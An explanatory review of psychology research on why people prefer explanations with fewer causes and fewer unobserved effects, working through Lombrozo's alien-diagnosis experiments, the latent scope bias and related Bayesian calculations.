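# Why people prefer explanations with fewer causes and fewer unobserved effects

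## Simple explanations, unobserved effects and what probability says about them

Several explanations often fit the same facts, and psychologists have studied how people choose among them. People tend to choose the explanation with fewer causes, or rate it as more likely, which is called the simplicity preference. They also tend to rate an explanation as less likely if it predicts effects nobody has checked, which is called the latent scope bias. Neither habit is a mistake in itself. For example, a doctor who assumes that a patient with a fever and a cough has one illness rather than two will usually be right. To find out when people go wrong, researchers needed cases with probabilities they could calculate, and much of the research relies on two invented cases that are simple enough to work out by hand.

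The psychologist Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to play doctor on a planet called Zorg, home to 750 aliens. One of them, Treda, has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels and never causes spots, while a Humel infection always causes spots and never sore minttels. Doctors on Zorg know of no other cause for either. The students then picked the "most satisfying" explanation from a list of the three diseases and the three possible pairs. Only two answers on the list are serious: Tritchet's syndrome alone, or Morad's disease together with a Humel infection. (Nobody knows what a minttel is, which is the point. Lombrozo paired a recognizable symptom with a meaningless one so that students could not lean much on what they already believed about illness.)

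In this literature, a simple explanation posits fewer causes than its rival, and a complex explanation posits more. The terms are relative, and calling an explanation simple does not mean it is better. Tritchet's syndrome, for example, is the simple explanation only because the alternative requires two diseases.

*Latent scope bias in categorization* (Sussman, Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2013) describes an imaginary Amazonian tribe, the Tokolo. About half of its members are hunters and the other half are spear fishermen. Both groups carry spears, but the fishermen also carry nets. You meet a tribesman with a spear, but you don't know whether he has a net. Is he more likely to be a hunter or a fisherman? This is a question about sorting a person into a group, but "he is a hunter" and "he is a fisherman" are also rival explanations of the spear, and later researchers have treated them that way.

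### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The same four terms apply to both choices. A base rate is how common a cause or an effect is in a population. If 50 of the 750 aliens have a disease, its base rate is 1 in 15. The prior probability of an explanation is how probable it is before we consider the effects to be explained. The likelihood is how probable the observed effects are if the explanation is true, which is narrower than the word's ordinary meaning. The posterior probability, which a doctor or a traveler in the Amazon wants to know, is how probable the explanation is given the observed effects.

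Bayes' rule connects them. For comparing two explanations its odds form is the handiest, and Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, uses it for the Tokolo case. Call the explanations H1 and H2 and the evidence E:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = P(H1) / P(H2) × P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the posterior odds, and the right side is the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods. If both explanations make the evidence equally probable, that ratio is 1 and the evidence does not change the odds.

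### One disease or two

Lombrozo gave base rates to later groups of students but not to the first. In one version, 50 of the aliens have D1, which causes both symptoms, 225 have D2, which causes only one of them, and 210 have D3, which causes only the other. These labels replace the original disease names, which Lombrozo swapped around from student to student.

The likelihoods are easy. These diseases always cause their symptoms, so an alien with D1 is certain to have both, and so is an alien with D2 and D3 together. The likelihood ratio is 1, and everything turns on the priors:

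P(D1) = 50/750 ≈ 0.067

P(D2 and D3) = 225/750 × 210/750 = 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.084

Of the aliens, 50 have D1 and 63 would have both D2 and D3. The odds of D1 against the pair are therefore about 4:5, so the doctor should lean slightly toward two diseases. About four aliens would have all three diseases and be counted in both groups, so about 109 aliens would have Treda's two symptoms. Of those, 46 percent have D1 and 58 percent have both D2 and D3.

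Multiplying the two base rates is correct only if the diseases are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change the probability of having the other. If aliens with D2 also tended to catch D3, more than 63 would have both, and D1 would be even less likely by comparison. If D2 and D3 seldom occurred together, D1 could be the more probable explanation. Lombrozo asked twenty undergraduates whether someone with one disease is more or less likely to have another, and they split ten to ten. This is consistent with a belief in independence but is weak evidence for it, because the form offered only "more" and "less", so even a person who believed in independence had to circle one of them.

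Lombrozo took "Treda has D1" to leave open whether Treda also has the other diseases (an agnostic explanation), rather than to mean that the others are absent (an atheist one). This reading favors the single disease. If each answer also ruled out the diseases it doesn't mention, the odds for the single disease would fall from 4:5 to 3:7 with the same base rates.

If the three diseases are equally common, at 50 aliens each, the single disease has a prior of 1/15 and the pair has a prior of 1/15 × 1/15, or 1/225, so the odds are 15:1 in favor of one disease. In general, if every disease has the base rate p, the priors are p and p², and the odds in favor of the single disease are 1:p. The rarer the diseases, the higher these odds, which reach 100:1 at a base rate of one in a hundred. Preferring one cause is then correct, as Stephan says for causes with equal and independent base rates. Lombrozo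 adds in a footnote that the base rate has to be below one half. That limit holds only on the stricter reading, in which naming one disease rules out the others. On the open reading, which Lombrozo used for the calculations, one disease is more probable than two at any equal base rate below 100 percent.

If 50 aliens have D1, the one-disease and two-disease explanations become equally likely only when about 197 aliens have D2 and 190 have D3, which makes each nearly four times as common as D1. Someone who knows nothing about the diseases and assumes they are all about equally rare therefore has good reason to choose the one-disease explanation.

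This is why some early evidence for a simplicity preference is weaker than it seems. In a 1993 experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, which Lombrozo recounts, people read that a woman named Cheryl felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. But three separate causes are unlikely to occur together. If each of the four possibilities had an independent probability of 1 in 15, pregnancy would be 225 times as likely as the combination of the other three. Read and Marcus-Newhall had also collected people's own probability estimates for the separate causes, and multiplying these made the three-cause explanation less probable than the simple one. Participants may therefore have preferred the pregnancy explanation because it was more probable, not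 because it was simpler.

Treda's case can separate the two motives because the competing explanations share no causes. Many older experiments in social psychology offered a choice between cause A and causes A and B together. On the open reading, the shorter explanation can never be less probable, since everyone who has both A and B also has A. Lombrozo instead offered a choice between A and the combination of B and C, which can be more probable than A if the base rates are right.

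### The unseen net

The tribesman is either a hunter or a fisherman. Each explanation involves one cause, but one predicts more things than the other.

In *How does the latent scope bias occur?*, Tsukamura, Wakai and colleagues (2022) give a medical version. A patient has a fever. One possible disease causes only fever, and another causes fever and raised blood glucose, but nobody has tested the patient's blood. An explanation's manifest scope is the set of observed effects it predicts, so fever is in the manifest scope of both diseases. Its latent scope is the set of effects it predicts whose presence or absence is unknown. Raised glucose is in the latent scope of the second disease, while the first disease's latent scope is empty. In the Tokolo example, the spear is in the manifest scope of both explanations, and the net is in the latent scope of "fisherman" only, so researchers call "hunter"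 the narrow explanation and "fisherman" the broad one.

Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, introduced latent scope and distinguished it from what philosophers of science call explanatory scope, the number of observed facts that a theory accounts for. Other things being equal, a theory with more explanatory scope is better. It was not obvious how people would treat unchecked predictions, and they might have preferred explanations that made more of those too. The definitions vary slightly between papers. Sussman and colleagues at one point count every effect that an explanation could account for, whether or not anyone can observe it. This makes no difference in the Tokolo case, because both explanations account for the spear and "fisherman" could also account for the net, so it has one more effect under either definition.

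The groups are equally large, so the prior odds are 1:1. Every hunter and every fisherman carries a spear, so both likelihoods are 1 and the posterior odds are still 1:1. For example, in a group of 50 hunters and 50 fishermen, all 100 Tokolo have spears, so seeing a spear rules out none of them.

Assuming that hunters never carry nets, seeing a net would show that the man is a fisherman, and seeing that he has none would show that he is a hunter. But half of the tribe has nets, so before anyone looks, the two outcomes are equally likely. Their effects cancel out, and the possibility of a net doesn't change the odds. Tsukamura and colleagues, who had people rate such cases on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, therefore take 50 percent as the right answer. Yet most people who have to pick one group pick the hunters.

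People would be right to prefer the explanation with fewer unobserved effects in a situation that is easy to confuse with this one, where the observed effect is picked at random. Sussman and colleagues describe two urns, one with three red and three green balls and the other with three red, three green and three yellow. If someone draws a ball at random from one of the urns and it is red, the odds are 3:2 that it came from the first, because half of that urn's balls are red and only a third of the other's are. Suppose instead that you have a detector that lights up whenever there is any red ball nearby. It would light up next to either urn, so the light doesn't help you tell which one you are beside. The traveler's glimpse of a spear is like the detector's light. It would be like the draw only if someone had picked one of the man's tools at random and named it. A hunter's tool would then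 always be the spear and a fisherman's only half the time, so the odds would favor the hunter by 2:1.

The 1:1 answer also assumes that the traveler would be just as likely to end up not knowing about the net with a hunter as with a fisherman. Sussman and colleagues stated explicitly that the information was missing. But a net is fairly large, so a person who noticed the spear and no net might reasonably suspect that there was no net. Stephan designed experiments around that suspicion.

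### Satisfying and probable

The researchers also asked different questions in the two scenarios. Lombrozo asked for the most satisfying explanation of Treda's symptoms, whereas Sussman and colleagues asked which group the tribesman was more likely to belong to. Bayes' rule can be used to show that an answer is wrong only for the question about likelihood. A student who knows that the odds are 4:5 against D1 can still find D1 the more satisfying explanation without making an error, but would be wrong to say that D1 is more probable.

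Lombrozo asked students for the "most satisfying" explanation so that they would treat the judgment as their own, since asking for the "most likely" one might have suggested which standard to apply. In the last experiment of the series, she asked one group for the "most likely" explanation to check how much the wording mattered. Khemlani and colleagues likewise asked for the most satisfying explanation in some of their experiments and for judgments of likelihood in others.

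In practice, how satisfying people find an explanation is hard to separate from how likely they think it is. Philosophers use "inference to the best explanation" to mean concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Lombrozo's 2016 review, *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, distinguishes an explanation's "loveliness", which includes its simplicity and breadth, from its "likeliness". In inference to the best explanation, loveliness guides the judgment of likeliness. But people could also find an explanation satisfying because it seems probable to them. Many of Lombrozo's students defended the explanation they found most satisfying by saying that it was more likely to be true.

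The word "satisfying" causes a further problem when the effects are unpleasant. Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024) concede in *The latent scope bias* that people may think they are being asked which explanation would have better consequences. In a medical scenario, the broad explanation predicts an extra symptom, so a participant might prefer the narrow one for the patient's sake. Stephan found a larger bias with "satisfying" than with a question about probability, but Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues found it no larger in two new experiments. In either case, answers about likelihood are the better evidence that people misjudge probabilities.

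### Counting causes and counting kinds

Ockham's razor, the medieval maxim against multiplying entities beyond necessity, is at best a weak reason to diagnose Treda with one disease. Philosophers mostly apply the razor to types: a theory that needs a new sort of particle, for example, requires more justification than one that doesn't. On Zorg, all three diseases exist whatever is wrong with Treda, so a diagnosis of D2 and D3 adds no new type of thing. It only identifies which known diseases one alien has. Lombrozo distinguishes types from tokens (a token is a single instance of a type) and doubts that a case for parsimony about types automatically carries over to tokens.

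One of the standard arguments for parsimony clearly doesn't apply to Treda's case. Statisticians penalize complex hypotheses because a flexible one can be adjusted to fit chance patterns in the data and then predict new data badly. Neither explanation of Treda's symptoms can be adjusted this way. Each predicts exactly two symptoms with certainty, so we have to use the base rates to choose between them.

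In discussions of AI, a one-mechanism analogy explains a system's behavior by comparing it to one familiar process, as when someone calls a language model autocomplete. A multi-factor account explains the same behavior by several contributing causes.

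## How often people choose one cause when two are more probable

Many people explain an alien's symptoms with a single disease even when the base rates make a pair of diseases more probable. To show this, an experimenter has to make the simple explanation less probable and let people choose by whatever standard they like. Two early experiments each met only one of these requirements.

In Read and Marcus-Newhall's 1993 experiment, described earlier, people were free to choose, but the single-cause explanation, Cheryl's pregnancy, was also the more probable one. According to Lombrozo, people rated it higher both when they judged how probable the explanations were and when they judged how good they were.

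Lagnado's 1994 master's thesis did include cases where the simple explanation was less probable. A patient had two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two diseases that cause one each. Lagnado told participants the probability of the single disease and the probability of having both of the others. Most participants preferred whichever explanation was more probable, and found the two equally good when the probabilities were equal. But the participants were 20 graduate students in computer science, and each saw the same problem several times with only the probabilities changed. Lagnado acknowledged that anyone with that training could guess what he was testing. He had also given them the probability of having both diseases, the one number that is hard to work out and that a real doctor seldom has.

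### Choices with and without base rates

Lombrozo's four experiments about aliens on the planet Zorg avoided both problems. In the first, 96 percent of the students who received no base rates chose the single disease, which is sensible if the diseases are about equally common. A second group chose between two diseases that each cause both symptoms, one present in 50 aliens and the other in 73, and 92 percent chose the more common one. Lombrozo also asked the students for their reasons. Of those who had chosen one disease over two, 39 percent wrote that an alien was more likely to have one disease than two. Another 39 percent wrote that one disease was enough to account for both symptoms, and 17 percent mentioned simplicity.

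In the second experiment, Lombrozo also told students how common each disease was. She divided 144 students into eight groups of 18 and gave each group different numbers. The disease that causes both symptoms always affected 50 of the 750 aliens. For one group, the other two diseases also affected 50 aliens each, which makes the single disease 15 times as probable as the pair. For another, they affected 610 and 620 aliens, which makes the pair ten times as probable as the single disease. She did not tell any of the students the probability of having both diseases.

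Overall, 71 percent of the students chose the single disease. Fewer chose it as the pair became more probable, so they paid attention to the base rates. But 39 percent still chose the single disease when the pair was ten times as probable.

Most of these students could have worked out the right odds. Lombrozo gave them a separate problem that required combining two probabilities, and 69 percent solved it. Those who solved it were hardly more likely to choose two diseases than those who did not.

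The students' written reasons suggest that many who chose the single disease did not know it was less probable. Although the students were asked for the "most satisfying" explanation, about half defended their choice as the more probable one, and this share changed little with the base rates. *Simplicity in Explanation* (Lombrozo and Rutstein, 2004), an earlier report on the same project, adds that many students gave this reason for choosing the single disease even when the pair was up to twice as likely.

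The students could still have been right if they believed that the diseases rarely occur together. Lombrozo and Rutstein found some sign of this belief in a survey of 20 people, where 80 percent said that having one disease makes a person less likely to have another with similar symptoms. (The earlier survey that split ten to ten did not mention similar symptoms.) But 80 percent said that someone who has read one book is more likely to have read another on a similar topic. So Lombrozo and Rutstein wrote a version of the Zorg problem about books. An alien knows two facts, and it has read either one book that contains both or two books that contain one each. If people preferred one disease because they believed that diseases rarely occur together, fewer people should have chosen the single book. Instead, 11 of 24 people chose the single cause in each version, with odds of 2:3 against it. Groups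 of 24 are too small to rule out a modest difference, but the belief that diseases rarely occur together does not seem to explain much of the preference.

### From choices to a prior of 79 percent

Lombrozo's estimate of the preference's strength is based on probability matching, the habit of choosing each option about as often as it is likely to be right. If two diseases are twice as probable as a single disease, a group of perfect matchers would choose the single disease a third of the time. In such a group, the share of people who choose an explanation can serve as an estimate of its probability.

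Lombrozo then fitted a logistic regression. Let s be the share of a group that chooses the single disease, and let r be the odds of the single disease against the pair, worked out from the base rates:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + b × ln(r)

Perfect matchers would have a = 0 and b = 1, and the equation would reduce to s / (1 − s) = r. If b is below 1, the group gives the base rates too little weight. If a is above 0, the group favors the single disease regardless of the base rates.

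The estimate for b was 0.80, which is not significantly different from 1. The estimate for a was 1.31, which is clearly above 0. If we treat b as 1, the equation becomes

s / (1 − s) = e^1.31 × r ≈ 3.7 × r

The students as a group therefore chose as if the odds for the single disease were about 3.7 times what the base rates made them. The 95 percent confidence interval for this factor runs from 2.3 to 6. When the base rates favor neither explanation, r is 1 and s is 3.7/4.7, or 79 percent, which is what Lombrozo means by a prior probability of 79 percent for the simple explanation.

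The priors in the calculations for Treda came from the base rates. Lombrozo instead treats the base rates as evidence, so the prior here, 79 percent, describes what people seem to believe about one disease versus two before they learn how common the diseases are.

The table compares five of the eight groups with two kinds of imaginary matchers. The first kind uses the base rates correctly, and the second multiplies the odds of the single disease by four.

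| Odds of the single disease against the pair | Students who chose the single disease | Matchers using the base rates | Matchers who multiply the odds by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| 9:10 | 89% | 47% | 78% |
| 2:3 | 61% | 40% | 73% |
| 1:2 | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 1:10 | 39% | 9% | 29% |

The factor of four fits much better, though not perfectly. With 18 students in a group, one student's choice moves the share by almost six percentage points, so errors of about ten points are not surprising.

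The estimate describes groups and does not show that each student holds a prior of 79 percent. A student who held that prior and always picked the explanation that then seemed more probable would choose the single disease at odds of 1:2 or 1:3 and the pair at 1:10. A group of such students would switch all at once somewhere between 1:3 and 1:10, but Lombrozo's students chose the single disease less often as the odds against it grew, with no sudden switch. A mixed group could produce this gradual decline without anyone matching probabilities. Some students might have no preference for one cause, others might give it up only when the evidence is strong, and a few might never give it up. Because each student answered for only one set of base rates, the results can't distinguish a shared prior from a mixture like this.

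Seventeen of the 144 students also seem to have misunderstood statements such as "this disease never causes purple spots", taking them to mean that an alien with the disease cannot have the spots at all. On that reading the pair of diseases is impossible and the single disease is the right answer, which all 17 gave. Without them, the estimated prior falls to 76 percent, or a factor of about three. Lombrozo identified these students from their written reasons, so others may have misread the problem without showing it in what they wrote.

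### Frequencies seen case by case

People rarely learn how common something is from a printed number, so in the third experiment Lombrozo showed 108 students 75 aliens for each disease, spread over ten screens for two seconds each. A sign such as a red dot on the forehead marked the aliens that had the disease. The students then chose an explanation for Treda's symptoms and estimated what percentage of the population had each disease.

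Students again often chose the single disease, with 96 percent doing so at odds of 15:1, 59 percent at 9:10, 56 percent at 1:2 and 41 percent at 1:10. The same regression gives a prior of 68 percent for the single disease, or a factor of about two. This time Lombrozo had replaced the students who misread the problem, so the comparable earlier figure is 76 percent, which does not differ significantly from 68 percent.

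Students who chose the single disease tended to overestimate how common it was. It affected 5 of the 75 aliens, or about 7 percent. When the odds were 1:2, students who had chosen the pair estimated on average that 8 percent of aliens had the single disease, while those who had chosen the single disease estimated 19 percent. At 1:10, the averages were 10 and 29 percent. The difference at 1:10 is not significant by itself because so few students chose the single disease, but the effect is clear when the two conditions are combined. Estimates for the other two diseases did not depend on which explanation a student had chosen.

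Errors of this size can make the less probable explanation seem more probable. At a ratio of 1:2, the other two diseases affected 36 and 37 percent of the aliens, so about 13 percent would have both. Someone who believed that 19 percent had the single disease would therefore have good reason to prefer it. At 1:10, the pair had a probability of 67 percent, so even an estimate of 29 percent for the single disease would not justify choosing it.

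Lombrozo argued that the choice distorted the memory, rather than a faulty memory leading to the choice, because the estimates were inflated only where the single disease was improbable. The lack of inflation at 15:1 is weaker support for this than it seems, since nearly everyone chose the single disease there and a faulty memory could have changed few choices. At 1:2 or 1:10, by contrast, students who happened to remember the disease as common would have been more likely to choose it. The 9:10 condition supports Lombrozo better, because a memory error could easily have swayed the choice there, yet the two groups gave similar estimates. A later experiment tested the direction of the effect by changing the order of the tasks.

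### Telling people how many have both diseases

In Lombrozo's fourth experiment, one group of students received base rates that put the odds of one disease versus two at 2:3. They were also told how many aliens had each combination of diseases, including about 73 with both of the diseases that cause one symptom each and 50 with the disease that causes both symptoms. Only 17 percent chose the single disease, compared with 61 percent in the second experiment, where students received the same base rates without the combined figures.

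The combined figures might have affected people's choices only by hinting that the experiment was about probability. To check this, Lombrozo gave another group only the base rates and asked for the "most likely" explanation, which is at least as strong a hint. In this group, 46 percent chose the single disease, significantly more than the 17 percent among people given the combined figures. The hint therefore doesn't fully explain the effect of the combined figures.

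The 46 percent is also the most direct evidence of error in the four experiments, because these students were judging likelihood. Those who chose the single disease were more likely to get the separate probability problem wrong, so some of them probably did not know how to combine two base rates. Asking for the "most likely" explanation may not have helped. The drop from 61 to 46 percent was not significant, and students given Lombrozo and Rutstein's disease problem, which was similar to the second experiment's task and had the same odds, also chose the single disease 46 percent of the time.

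Lombrozo concludes that people rely on simplicity when they are unsure of the probabilities and drop it when someone states them clearly. This would explain why Lagnado's students, who knew the probability of having both diseases, showed no preference for one cause. But the figure of 73 aliens both removes the need to multiply and corrects any belief that the two diseases seldom occur together. The experiment does not show which of these mattered more.

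### Children and adults with a bag of chips

In *Occam's Rattle* (2012), Bonawitz and Lombrozo turned the problem into a game for four- and five-year-olds. A toy had a light, a fan and a bin for chips. A red chip dropped into the bin seemed to turn on the light, a green chip the fan, and a blue chip both, though the experimenter was working the toy with a hidden switch. Each child helped count the chips into a container. The experimenter poured them into a bag, then knocked it over toward the bin as if by accident, and the light and the fan both came on. The experimenter said that one or two chips might have fallen in and asked the child what they were.

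Bonawitz and Lombrozo always used one blue chip and added more red and green chips to make the two-chip explanation more probable. They ran the game with 16 children and 16 adults in each of four conditions.

| Red and green chips in the bag | Odds of any draw with a blue chip against red and green | Odds of a blue chip alone against red and green | Children: blue / red and green / other | Adults: blue / red and green |
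|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of each | 1:1 | 1:3 | 8 / 1 / 7 | 6 / 10 |
| 6 of each | 1:2 | 1:6 | 10 / 3 / 3 | 2 / 14 |
| 12 of each | 1:4 | 1:12 | 6 / 9 / 1 | 3 / 13 |
| 18 of each | 1:6 | 1:18 | 5 / 10 / 1 | 1 / 15 |

The children favored one cause but also took account of the number of chips of each color. When there were three red and three green chips, eight children said that a blue chip had fallen in, and one said that a red and a green chip had. More children named the pair as the number of red and green chips increased, but five of 16 still named the blue chip when there were 18 of each.

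The adults mostly said red and green, and Bonawitz and Lombrozo conclude that probability alone can account for their answers. How well it does depends on which odds we use. Bonawitz and Lombrozo labeled the first condition 1:1 because they counted every draw that included the blue chip, even with a second chip, as agreeing with the simple explanation. But they classed an answer as simple only if the person named the blue chip alone, and a blue chip alone was a third as likely as a red and a green. If the 64 adults had matched probabilities, they would have named the blue chip about 19 times by the looser odds and about 8 times by the stricter odds. They named it 12 times. The adults come close to probability matching by the stricter odds, which fit how people answered, but would seem to avoid the simple explanation by the looser odds. The children's preference looks stronger by the stricter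 odds, because the blue chip was less probable than the labels suggest.

All of these odds assume that the bag was as likely to drop one chip as two. A child who thought that a tipped bag usually drops one chip would have good reason to say blue. In an earlier report of the experiment, *Ockham's razor as inductive bias in preschooler's causal explanations*, Bonawitz et al. note that the children named one chip 33 times and two chips 30 times. These counts fit the assumption but don't show that the children shared it.

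Bonawitz and Lombrozo addressed this problem in a second experiment. The experimenter picked up chips with a toy claw and told 40 children that the claw took one chip or two equally often. The researchers also changed the colors, so that children could not match a red chip to a red light, and kept the total at 37 chips in both conditions. Each child was supposed to play both conditions, but more than half repeated their first answer in the second round, so the researchers used only the first round. In the 1:1 condition, 10 of 20 children named the single chip and 5 named the pair. In the 1:6 condition, 6 named the single chip and 13 named the pair.

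Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that these adults, unlike the students who read about Zorg, ignored simplicity because they could judge the probabilities in the game well enough without it. Adults could see at a glance that blue was rare in a bag with one blue chip among 36 others, whereas students who read that two diseases affect 268 and 280 of 750 aliens had to multiply to work out how likely an alien was to have both. The questions also differed, since the experimenter asked the adults what had fallen into the toy, while most of Lombrozo's students had to say which explanation they found satisfying.

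### Which causes people count

In the experiments described so far, none of the causes produces another, but in real explanations one often does. Suppose that Billy is tired because he sleeps badly and has lost weight because he eats too little. Depression can cause both poor sleep and a loss of appetite. Adding depression raises the number of causes from two to three, but the two problems no longer have to arise separately, so the explanation could count as either simpler or more complex.

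Pacer and Lombrozo's *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017) compares counting all the causes in an explanation with counting only the root causes, which are those that no other cause in the explanation accounts for. In Billy's case, the explanation that includes depression has three causes but only one root cause, while the explanation without it has two causes, both of them root causes.

The researchers wrote two versions of this problem, both set on Zorg, and gave some of the old disease names new roles. In the chain version, Tritchet's disease causes both of Treda's symptoms, and Hummel's disease is one of several causes of Tritchet's. In the diamond version, the symptoms appear only when an alien has both Tritchet's and Morad's disease. Hummel's disease can cause both, but an alien can also develop them independently. Participants chose between an explanation in which Hummel's disease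 is the root cause and one in which Treda does not have it.

| Explanation | Causes in total | Root causes |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: Hummel's → Tritchet's → symptoms | 2 | 1 |
| Chain: Tritchet's → symptoms | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond: Hummel's → Tritchet's and Morad's → symptoms | 3 | 1 |
| Diamond: Tritchet's and Morad's → symptoms | 2 | 2 |

People who prefer explanations with the fewest causes should leave out Hummel's disease in both versions, while those who prefer the fewest root causes should include it in the diamond and have no preference in the chain.

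Among 36 participants given no information about frequencies, 44 percent included Hummel's disease in the chain and 83 percent included it in the diamond. We would expect this pattern if people count root causes. Counting root causes also fits the original Zorg experiments, where every disease was a root cause, so both ways of counting gave the same answer.

The participants may have assumed that an alien is unlikely to develop Tritchet's and Morad's separately, which would make Hummel's disease the more probable explanation. Pacer and Lombrozo therefore showed 291 new participants a sample of 120 aliens, ten at a time, with colored boxes showing which diseases each alien had. Unlike Lombrozo's earlier students, these participants could see how often the diseases occurred together. In one condition, 36 aliens had Tritchet's and Morad's without Hummel's and 18 had all three, so the odds were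 2:1 against Hummel's disease. Participants who matched their choices to those odds would include Hummel's a third of the time, but 69 percent of those who saw the diamond version included it. In the chain version, participants' choices followed the frequencies.

The regression for the diamond version gives a prior of 69 percent for the explanation with one root cause, close to the 68 percent from Lombrozo's experiment with aliens on a screen. But a constant prior does not describe these choices very well. Participants followed probability matching when the frequencies favored Hummel's disease, but departed from it when the frequencies were even or unfavorable to Hummel's. They also gave the frequencies only about half the weight that matchers would. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people trust what they have seen in brief displays less than a printed number. This could also explain why the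 preference persisted here, although printing the combined figures had nearly removed it in Lombrozo's fourth experiment.

The options are unbalanced because the explanation without Hummel's disease is an atheist one, which rules the disease out although nobody has tested for it. Some people may dislike ruling something out without evidence, whatever they think about the number of causes. But the chain version rules out the same thing, and more than half of the participants accepted it there when they had no information about frequencies.

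### Choosing first and remembering afterward

Participants also estimated how many of the 120 aliens had each combination of diseases. Pacer and Lombrozo calculated how far each person's estimates were skewed toward the explanation with Hummel's disease. For example, if 18 aliens had all three diseases and 54 had only Tritchet's and Morad's, the true difference is −36. Someone who remembers 25 and 40 has a difference of −15, so their estimates are skewed toward Hummel's disease by 21 aliens. Participants who had chosen Hummel's disease gave estimates more skewed toward it than those who had not.

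To find out which came first, the researchers repeated the diamond version with 168 participants. In half of the conditions, people chose an explanation before estimating the frequencies, and in the other half they estimated first. Those who estimated first also answered an unrelated question about a sneezing person, so that both groups waited equally long.

Faulty memory does not seem to be the whole cause, because it mattered whether people chose an explanation before or after recalling the frequencies when those frequencies did not favor Hummel's disease. Choosing first widened the gap in memory between people who picked Hummel's disease and those who did not, by about 27 aliens when the odds were even and by about 13 when they were 3:1 against it. When the odds were 3:1 in favor, the order made no detectable difference. The errors of people who chose first leaned further toward the explanation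 they had picked, but were no larger overall.

This supports Lombrozo's earlier claim that committing to an improbable simple explanation distorts memory. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the researchers assigned the task order but participants chose their own explanations. The order did not noticeably change how many people chose Hummel's disease, which makes it less likely that the groups being compared contained different kinds of people.

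The last experiment varied how reliably Hummel's disease causes the other two. In the strong condition, 18 of the 19 aliens with Hummel's had both, and in the weak condition 18 of 39 did. The odds that Treda had Hummel's were the same in every condition, since 18 of the 54 aliens with both Tritchet's and Morad's had it. Participants chose Hummel's more often when it was a stronger cause, though they should have chosen it equally often if they cared only about whether Treda had it. Even in the weak condition 53 percent chose it, compared with the 33 percent that matching predicts. Pacer and Lombrozo take this to mean that people value root causes because a strong one is useful for predicting and controlling its effects.

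All four experiments asked people for the most satisfying explanation rather than the most probable one, so their distorted memories are better evidence of a mistake than their choices are. Pacer and Lombrozo also excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing questions about the instructions. The main results held when they relaxed these criteria, but the people who remained had still read the problem with some care.

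## Why one cause seems more likely than it is

Difficulty multiplying base rates only partly explains why people favor one cause. In the second Zorg experiment, students who could combine two probabilities chose the single disease almost as often as those who could not. Psychologists have since proposed several other reasons. People may treat a small number of causes as a sign that an explanation is probable. They may overlook the causes that an explanation rules out. They may like any method that gets a result with fewer parts, or they may find one cause easier to think about than two. Any of these would lead people to give Treda the same diagnosis, so experimenters have had to look for cases where they would lead to different answers.

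### Fewer causes as a sign of probability

Someone who has to guess the priors and likelihoods may reasonably guess higher values for the single disease. Bayes' rule will then give it a higher posterior probability, and the person will have made no mistake. *From Probability to Consilience* (2020), a Bayesian account of what people value in explanations, places simplicity in the prior. It would be a mistake to count simplicity again after calculating the posterior from the prior and the likelihood.

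Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, tested whether people do this. They ran two studies, each with 233 American adults, who read three stories like Treda's. The stories said only that a disease "can cause" its symptoms, so both the likelihoods and the priors were uncertain. Some participants estimated the probability of each explanation, and others rated how satisfying each one was on a 100-point scale.

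In the first study, participants also had to estimate the priors and likelihoods themselves. On average, they gave the single disease a prior of 33 percent and the pair 23 percent. They thought the single disease would produce both symptoms 81 percent of the time and the pair 66 percent of the time. In the second study, the story included these numbers. Each new participant received the estimates of one person from the first study, so both groups worked with the same figures.

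The table shows how many points higher people rated the single disease than the pair. The adjusted figures are estimates from statistical models of what this gap would be if the two explanations had equal priors and equal likelihoods.

| | Probability, as rated | Probability, adjusted | Satisfaction, as rated | Satisfaction, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People estimated the priors and likelihoods | 35 | 28 | 37 | 28 |
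| The story supplied them | 21 | 13 | 28 | 24 |

When people were given the numbers, they relied on simplicity about half as much to judge probability. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo conclude that people use simplicity in place of a calculation they find hard, and rely on it less when part of the calculation is done for them. The preference in satisfaction ratings fell only from 28 to 24, which was not a significant change. People therefore seem to find one cause satisfying for some reason besides how probable it seems.

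The 13 points that remain are weaker evidence of a mistake than they seem. The model adds separate contributions from an explanation's own prior and likelihood, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies the two and compares the result with the rival's. With the average estimates, the product is about 27 percent for the single disease (33 percent times 81 percent) and about 15 percent for the pair (23 percent times 66 percent). If exactly one of the explanations is true, their probabilities are then about 64 and 36 percent, a gap of 28 points. The participants who had the numbers favored the single disease by only 21 points, so some of the 13 points could come from the way the model adjusts the ratings. This does not show that the participants reasoned well, because the numbers varied a great deal from person to person and a proper check would apply Bayes' rule to each person's own set. The drop from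 28 to 13 is firmer evidence of a mistake, since it compares people who had the same numbers.

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo also measured how much weight people gave to the priors. In the second study, raising an explanation's prior by 10 points raised its probability rating by about 5 points but its satisfaction rating by only about 2. In the first study, priors had no detectable effect on satisfaction. *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (2013) found similar results when it compared several formal methods of picking an explanation with people's own choices. The methods that fit best were based on what would happen if someone intervened on a cause, or on how well a hypothesis did relative to its rivals. Methods based on posterior probability alone fit worse.

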